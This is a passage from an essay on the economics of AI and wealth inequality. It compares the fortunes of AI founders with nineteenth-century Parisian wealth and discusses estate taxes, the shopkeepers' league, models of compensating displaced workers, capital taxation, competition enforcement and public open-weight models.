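The main problem for ordinary savers is that much of the growth happened before they could buy shares. Anthropic's value rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, while its shares weren't listed on any stock exchange. The gain went mostly to founders, employees, investment funds and large companies such as Google and Amazon. Savers who owned shares in Google or Amazon got a small part of it indirectly.

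In the Caltech interview, Rosenthal describes a society struggling against a trend toward ever larger businesses that create fortunes only for their founders. That makes today look more like the early nineteenth century than like 1912, when the rich were mostly heirs. Many of the leading AI founders are in their forties, so their children may not inherit until the 2060s.

### Wide ownership is not equal ownership

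Share ownership is much more common now than it was in nineteenth-century Paris. The Federal Reserve found in its 2022 survey that 58 percent of American families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. If AI makes companies more profitable, most American families should gain something.

Most American families that own shares own very little, with a median holding of $52,000. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts for 2025, the richest tenth of households owned about 87 percent of all the shares that households held outside workplace pensions, and the poorest half owned about 1 percent. Piketty and colleagues estimate that the richest tenth of the French population also owned about 87 percent of all wealth in France in 1910.

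In late 2025, Nvidia made up about 8 percent of the main American share index, so a family with $52,000 in an index fund would have had about $4,200 in Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price doubled, the family would gain about $4,200 and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, would gain $175 billion. The family's one-time gain would be less than the $4,800 in pay that Apollo estimates a worker in the occupations most exposed to AI misses out on every year.

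Today's middle class still has wealth in housing and pensions that most Parisians lacked before 1914. In the United States around 2010, the 40 percent of people just below the richest tenth owned about 26 percent of all wealth, compared with the 3 to 4 percent their counterparts held in Paris before 1914. A family that owns its home outright can better withstand losing a professional job, even if it owns no part of the AI industry.

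### People rich in both salary and capital

In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, the inequality economist Branko Milanovic expects people who earn a high salary and own a lot of shares to do well if companies use AI on a massive scale. He calls people "homoploutic" if they are in both the top tenth of earners and the top tenth of capital owners. They are about 3 percent of the US population. If pay and capital were unrelated, only about 1 percent of people would be in both groups.

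Milanovic imagines a society with four classes:

- People whose skills AI has made useless, living on permanent benefits.
- Service workers whose jobs AI can't yet do, on low or moderate pay and afraid of losing it.
- The homoploutic class, which can use its high income to buy shares in the most profitable companies.
- The extraordinarily rich, who might number in the thousands.

There is no secure middle class in this picture. The service workers have middle incomes, but they earn far less than the two groups above them and could fall into the group below. The most important division is within the professions, between senior staff with large shareholdings and junior staff without them.

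The haute bourgeoisie of 1912 only partly resembles the homoploutic class, whose members have high incomes from both work and capital, since no salary in Paris could match the income from a great inheritance. An employee who joined a successful AI developer early can now earn a large salary and also build a fortune from shares. But the children of such employees could inherit the shares and live off them without working, as the old rentiers did.

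Milanovic presents this as a sketch and doubts that anyone can predict the effects of such a general technology. The bottom class would form only if workers were displaced on a mass scale, which hasn't happened so far. Milanovic also allows that people in the middle of the wealth distribution might gain from owning capital. If they did, a rise in capital's share of income might not by itself increase inequality.

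A reader also objected that if most people have little to spend, it isn't obvious who will buy what AI produces. Companies usually make more money by selling something to ten million people for a dollar than to ten people for a million dollars. The owners could spend more on data centres, land or services for themselves, but businesses that depend on mass sales would suffer.

### AI as an asset that yields rent

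Milanovic assumes that the owners of AI will make money, although several developers have lost a lot. In *From human capital to asset ownership*, the sociologist Tholen (2026) tries to explain where the owners' income will come from by treating AI as an asset they charge others to access, much as a landlord charges for a building.

High costs keep most competitors out, and customers who have built their systems around one supplier find it expensive to leave. Tholen adds that the owners make AI scarcer than it has to be by keeping their models and data secret. OpenAI and Anthropic collect rent from their users and pay it to chip and cloud companies.

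Tholen's most useful point is that AI can weaken professionals' bargaining position. A tax lawyer could charge high fees because few people knew as much about tax. Once an employer can get similar knowledge cheaply from AI, the lawyer has less to bargain with, whichever company made it. Competition between developers doesn't help the lawyer, because it makes the substitute cheaper. The owner of a cloud company can also leave the shares to a child, which a lawyer can't do with a law degree.

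The claim about rent is harder to assess. Tholen discusses an objection from the Marxist scholars Maher and Aquanno, who argue that income counts as rent only if it stays above the average rate of profit, and that even leading technology companies don't meet this test. Tholen answers that whether income is rent depends on how a company gets it, not on how high the company's profit is, and describes the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic as an early investment phase.

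On that answer, no company's accounts could count against the theory, because a loss means that the company is preparing to collect rent and a profit means that it has begun to. A better test is whether customers can leave. AI developers' customers often can, so the description of a rent collector fits Nvidia and the large cloud companies better than it fits the developers.

### If the shares lose their value

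All these fortunes depend on share prices, which can fall much faster than they rose. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. It recovered within months, but some companies take far longer. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then lost more than 80 percent of their value and didn't return to their old peak until December 2025, even though the internet became as important as Cisco's investors had hoped.

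Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway and reported in 1849 that they had fallen from £120 to £20. French savers later lost what they had lent to Russia when the revolutionary government refused to repay it.

New technology can also hurt capitalists who own none of it. Milanovic expects AI to make some existing capital worthless, and people with the "wrong" investments could become poor along with the workers AI replaces. The owner of a translation agency, for example, might lose both the business and the savings invested in it. If companies spend enough on AI, the average rate of profit could fall even as total profits rise.

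A crash would reduce the largest fortunes by the most dollars, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce inequality. A founder with $10 billion in shares who lost 80 percent would still have $2 billion, which would earn $80 million a year at 4 percent. An engineer at the same company with $2 million in shares would be left with $400,000 and might also lose their job. The founder could wait for a recovery or buy from people who had to sell. The railways kept running after 1849, and anyone who bought shares like Brontë's at £20 was entitled to the later dividends.

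## Taxes, competition law and political pressure

Taxes reduce what heirs keep, and a company's shares lose value if the law lets competitors in. French governments both reduced and increased private wealth. During the Revolution, the state seized the convents and monasteries of Paris and put them up for sale, and the glut let people with money buy buildings cheaply. The restored monarchy of 1815 to 1830 then paid nearly a billion francs to people who had fled the Revolution and lost their property, many of them nobles. Later governments taxed large inheritances and department stores.

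### What the estate tax did to French heirs

Before 1902, children paid a flat 1 percent tax on what they inherited. A reform that year made the tax progressive, with a top rate of 5 percent, which had risen to 35 percent by the mid-1930s.

The table shows what these rates meant for a fortune of 10 million francs that earns 4 percent, or 400,000 francs, a year. The heir wants to leave a fortune that, after tax, has grown as fast as the economy, at 1 percent a year. The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years and that the top rate applies to the whole estate, which overstates the tax a little.

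| Tax rate | Share of income to reinvest | Left to spend in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 26 percent | 297,000 francs |
| 5 percent | 29 percent | 283,000 francs |
| 35 percent | 62 percent | 154,000 francs |

The 1902 reform hardly mattered to a careful heir, but at the tax rate of the 1930s, a family that kept spending as before would see its fortune shrink with every death.

Piketty and colleagues treat taxation as a secondary cause of the fall of the great fortunes. They argue that war, inflation and the Great Depression destroyed much of the wealth, and that progressive taxes on incomes and estates "probably" stopped the rich from rebuilding it. They have good evidence for the effect of the shocks. Between 1914 and 1945 the incomes of the richest French people fell because their income from capital collapsed, while the best-paid employees kept roughly the same share of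 all wages.

The evidence on taxation is weaker. The top 1 percent's share of wealth in Paris fell by another 11 percentage points between 1956 and 1994, with no comparable war or depression to explain it. Taxes may have caused the fall, but so may fast growth, which let younger people save more than their parents had and made old fortunes smaller by comparison. If Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal are right that inequality in Paris began to fall only with the Depression, the fall started in the same decade as the 35 percent rate, which makes the effects of the Depression and taxation even harder to separate.

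The French tax applied to fortunes that other events had already reduced, so an estate tax alone would reduce AI fortunes more slowly. It would also collect little for several decades from founders who are now in their forties.

### The league against the department stores

Shopkeepers cared about the *patente*, a tax that every French business paid, and had little reason to worry about a tax on 10 million francs. They complained that a department store selling cloth, gloves, umbrellas and furniture paid too little *patente* compared with the separate shops it competed with. They wanted it to pay as if each department were a shop of its own.

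In 1888 they formed the Ligue syndicale du travail, de l'industrie et du commerce. It had about 6,000 members that July and 148,000 six years later, roughly half of them in Paris. Its strongest support came from clothing and luxury goods shops in the city centre.

Parliament raised the tax on the largest stores, notably in 1893, but by less than the league wanted. Prussia went further in 1900 with a special tax on department stores with annual sales above 400,000 marks. The stores kept growing, and the Kaufhaus des Westens, still one of Germany's largest, opened just outside Berlin in 1907. A store that can undercut its neighbours by 10 percent can pay a 2 percent tax on its sales and still charge less than they do.

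The league may also have been wrong to blame department stores. The historian Philip Nord argued in *Paris Shopkeepers and the Politics of Resentment* (1986) that they brought customers to the small shops nearby. In Nord's account, new boulevards and cheap transport had already drawn trade away from the old shopping streets, and the slump of the 1880s then ruined many of the craftsmen and shops that depended on luxury goods. The Palais-Royal, once a fashionable place to shop, became half deserted. But a department store such as the Bon Marché was an easier target than a slump, because it could be taxed.

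Many of the people who spoke for small business had never run one. Crossick describes congresses at which Catholic and conservative lawyers, economists and officials urged shopkeepers to rely less on the state and to set up credit co-operatives, buying groups and technical classes. They also supported some of the shopkeepers' demands, such as fairer taxes, changes to bankruptcy law and closer regulation of travelling traders. Some small owners still resented them. At a congress in 1901, Vander Cruyssen, of the carpet makers' association in Ghent, complained about outsiders "who designate yourselves the defenders of the petite bourgeoisie."

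### Whether small owners moved to the right

For much of the century, small owners in Paris threatened the government from the left. Many served in the National Guard, a part-time militia. In 1830 and February 1848, their units stood aside or turned against the king, and the revolutions succeeded. In June 1848, they stayed loyal to the new republic and helped put down a workers' uprising.

*Shopkeepers and Master Artisans in Nineteenth-Century Europe* (Crossick and Haupt, 1984) links a developing crisis among small owners to a shift to right-wing nationalist or Catholic movements at the end of the century. Paris fits this pattern well. The league's activists were still on the left in 1890, but by 1900 they supported the Nationalists, who won the city elections that year.

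Economic troubles can't fully explain the shopkeepers' move to the right, since the slump had come in the 1880s, when they were radical republicans. Nord puts more weight on what the parties offered, and on this view the shopkeepers changed their allies more than their opinions. Socialists were turning towards collective ownership and supported consumer co-operatives, which let workers buy groceries without going through a shopkeeper. The far right courted the shopkeepers' league when the left had lost interest in it.

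Other countries went different ways:

- In Germany, according to *The Politics of Economic Despair*, intense competition led shopkeepers to look for political solutions even though the retail market was growing, and many later turned to the Nazi party.
- In Belgium, the Catholic Party had a practical reason to court small owners. Crossick explains that its reform of 1893 gave every man a vote but gave extra votes to men with property or education.
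- In Britain, shopkeepers argued mostly about local taxes and never built a comparable national movement. Crossick and Haupt's book includes a chapter that calls Britain "the urban and liberal case."
- In the United States, independent merchants campaigned against chain stores in the 1920s and 1930s. *The anti-chain store movement and the politics of consumption* treats this as a populist movement against monopoly, whose members saw themselves as speaking for "the people."

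The American merchants were probably the most successful. More than half the states taxed chains at some point. Indiana's tax, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1931, ran from $3 a year for a single shop to $25 for each shop beyond the twentieth. In 1936 Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricted the discounts that suppliers could give to large buyers. The act used competition law to protect small competitors, and customers paid for some of that protection in higher prices.

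Right-wing governments often disappointed the small owners who had hoped for their help. When Mussolini's government introduced shop licences in 1926, established retailers gained more than small traders did. The Vichy regime in wartime France praised artisans but gave some, such as hairdressers, little protection.

So these voters did move to the right in some places, but the move wasn't economically inevitable. It depended on which party wanted their votes and what rival parties offered. Also, most of the evidence is about business owners. In Paris, Nationalist candidates did best in districts with many small shopkeepers and white-collar workers, but district figures can't show how the clerks there voted.

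### Paying compensation out of the gains from AI

Nineteenth-century politicians rarely tried to compensate the people who lost from a new technology. Jackson and Kanik work out what it would take to compensate those who lose from AI. In their model, AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of the "builders" who produce it. Total output grows, so there is always enough to compensate the workers who lose. The tax required depends on the government's goal.

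One aim is to keep replaceable workers at the standard of living they had before AI. A more ambitious aim is to keep their share of the total the same, so that everyone gains equally. The table shows both for the simplest version of the model, with one replaceable worker and one builder who each earned 50 before AI. AI productivity is 1 when firms first have a reason to use it.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's pay | Builder's pay | Tax on builder to restore the worker's 50 | Tax on builder to share equally |
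|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | 33 | 75 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 17 | 150 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 16% | 48% |

The first tax rises and then falls. At first the worker's losses grow quickly compared with the builder's income. Later the worker has little left to lose, while the builder keeps getting richer, so a smaller share of the builder's income covers the losses. If the shift to AI ends early, the tax may never start to fall. The second tax always rises, because the gap between the two wages keeps widening.

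These results mean a government can't set one tax rate and leave it. They also mean the hardest political period comes fairly early, when the necessary tax is near its highest and builders aren't yet enormously rich.

If a single company produced all the AI, a tax on its profits would at first raise too little to cover the replaceable worker's loss. When AI productivity is 4, the monopolist in the same example earns 12, while the worker has lost 15. Even a tax that took almost all the profit would leave a gap of about 3, which the builder would have to cover. The gap is larger relative to the loss when AI has only just passed the point where firms begin to use it. If AI gets twice as far past that point, the worker's loss roughly doubles but the monopolist's profit roughly quadruples, so profit catches up only later.

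Builders also do worse under monopoly once the government protects the worker. With competition, the builder keeps 75 after paying enough to bring the worker back up to 50. With a monopoly, the builder keeps 57 if the government doesn't tax the monopoly's profit, and at most 69 if it taxes away nearly all of that profit.

The main weakness of these results is that nobody in the model reacts to the tax. Builders work just as hard at a rate of 48 percent as at zero, and they don't move abroad. Real AI engineers change countries fairly often, and the countries they might move to would welcome them.

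### Taxes on AI companies and their owners

The builders in Jackson and Kanik's model can also stand for scarce chips, energy or land, and the tax would then fall on their owners.

Some AI developers have said they expect something like this. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies." They also cite a 2026 proposal from OpenAI to rely more on capital taxes, such as higher taxes on the largest capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. Both companies have made more losses than profits so far, so a profit tax would cost them little now.

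That is also the strongest objection to a special tax on developers' profits. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. If it earned that much every quarter, a 50 percent tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year, while Apollo estimates that workers in the most exposed occupations are missing out on $28 billion a year. Nvidia's profit of $120 billion is a far better target, but most people who talk about taxing AI companies don't have chip makers in mind.

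A tax on revenue would bring in money sooner. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3 percent of what developers earn each time somebody uses a model. Three percent of the $10.9 billion in revenue that Anthropic expected for that quarter would be $327 million. But developers could pass much of the tax on to their customers, and it would discourage useful applications of AI along with harmful ones. Any special tax also requires legislators to define what it covers. The French Parliament had to decide when a large shop became a department store, and a modern legislature would have to decide how much of Google's profit comes from AI.

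A general tax on capital avoids that problem. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent after a reform in 2017. A firm can therefore save tax by replacing an employee with a machine even if the machine is no better. The usual objection is that higher taxes on capital discourage investment, including some that would have raised wages.

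American law has moved in the opposite direction. The budget act of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company with large enough profits that buys $1 billion of AI chips can cut that year's federal tax bill by $210 million. The company would have received most of this relief eventually, but getting it at once is worth a lot to companies that are building data centres as fast as they can.

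### A share for everyone

Governments could also try to make more people owners. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982.

If a government pays $100 billion for AI company shares worth $100 billion, its citizens are no richer. They gain only if the shares do better than investors already expect, and they lose if the shares fall, as Cisco's did after 2000. Citizens gain for certain only if the companies hand over shares for nothing or at a discount, which amounts to a tax on the existing owners. A government that depends on AI dividends may also hesitate to regulate the companies that pay them.

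Two American measures of 2025 are partial steps in this direction. The same budget act gives each child born a citizen between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000, invested in a fund of American shares. With Nvidia at about 8 percent of the main share index, roughly $80 of that would be in Nvidia. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. Intel was struggling, so this looked more like a rescue than a way to share the profits of AI.

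### Competition enforcement

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or make a dominant company share the assets that keep rivals out. The most relevant American case so far began over search engines. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for its AI assistant Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious rivals in search.

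Competition does more for customers than for the workers AI replaces. In Jackson and Kanik's model, those workers earn more under monopoly because AI stays expensive, so breaking up the monopoly and doing nothing else would make them worse off. If they are compensated, they do better under competition, because it produces more to share. Displaced workers have more reason to want competition in Athey and Scott Morton's model, where higher AI prices don't bring back jobs.

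### A public model behind the frontier

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that countries without a leading developer, including those in Europe, jointly fund an open-weight model to stop developers from charging too much and to give firms a fallback. The model would stay one or two steps behind the best commercial ones.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe their proposal as a fallback in case the leading developers or their governments ration access to the best models or use it as a weapon, or a single company locks in the whole market. If neither happens, the countries still have useful shared infrastructure. Under an earlier plan, a European AI laboratory would have stopped publishing its models as they became more capable, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo want theirs to stay open by default.

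They think the cost is manageable. In 2025, private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese developers made some of the best open-weight models. The Chinese figure excludes public money, so it probably understates what those models cost to develop.

The public model in their proposal wouldn't have to make a profit to hold down prices. Cornish mine owners similarly made nothing directly from the monthly engine reports they paid for, but they got better engines without paying royalties. A reader of the proposal missed this part of the argument when asking why Europe should spend public money on developing models if doing so is unprofitable, instead of supporting companies that use AI and letting American developers compete to supply them.

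A harder objection is that free open-weight models already exist. European firms can download a Chinese model, so a public one adds something only if it is better, if firms trust it more, or if Chinese developers stop publishing theirs. It would also have to keep up, because a model that was one step behind in 2027 and four steps behind in 2030 would hardly limit anyone's prices.

### Which owners might want redistribution

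Marx's bankers and manufacturers disagreed about taxes because they earned their money in different ways, and the owners of AI may disagree for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) imagines an economy in which AI has replaced all skilled workers and the owners of technology control policy. People in this economy buy necessities first, and luxuries only if they have money left.

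Suppose every worker earns 100 and every good costs 10, of which 5 is profit. Workers can then afford the ten most necessary goods. The owner who makes the fifth most necessary good already sells to everybody and wants no tax on profits. The owner who makes the twelfth sells nothing and would like a tax of exactly one third on all profits, paid out equally to workers, because it would raise their incomes to 120 and let them buy the eleventh and twelfth goods too. If the state can't collect that much, this owner may prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers keep their salaries.

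When the owners compete by lobbying, those who make necessities can pay more for influence because they have more customers. If the makers of necessities get to set the tax, they set it at zero.

The model leaves out exports and sales to other businesses, and it gives workers no political power. But it suggests which businesses might support redistribution. A company that sells holidays or cars to office workers has more to lose from their decline than one that sells electricity.

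### How displaced professionals might respond

There is little direct evidence on how people vote after AI takes their work, partly because so few people know that it has happened to them. In the closest research, on industrial robots, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that people in western Europe whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. But robots mostly replaced factory workers, and graduates have different political habits. By contrast, Jackson and Kanik mention the Free Silver movement in the United States in the 1890s, whose supporters wanted to expand the money supply, as an example of technological disruption that led to demands for redistribution.

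Professionals who could act together have so far sought rules for their own trades. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or paying them less because AI had written a first draft. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. Supporters argued that the ban would protect patients, and it may well do so, but it also protects therapists from competition, much as licensing protects shopkeepers.

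These groups already had a union or a professional association, and their members still had jobs, while a graduate who never gets hired has neither. Members of the Paris league worked in the same few trades and often on the same few streets, so they could meet, march and agree on whom to blame. Graduates applying for the same jobs may never meet each other.

People can still blame the wrong cause, as the shopkeepers may have done. Voters could blame AI for jobs lost to high interest rates, or blame immigrants or the government for jobs lost to AI. Politicians will offer them explanations either way. Whether these voters turn left, right or away from politics may depend on which party takes an interest in them first, as it did in Paris in the 1890s.
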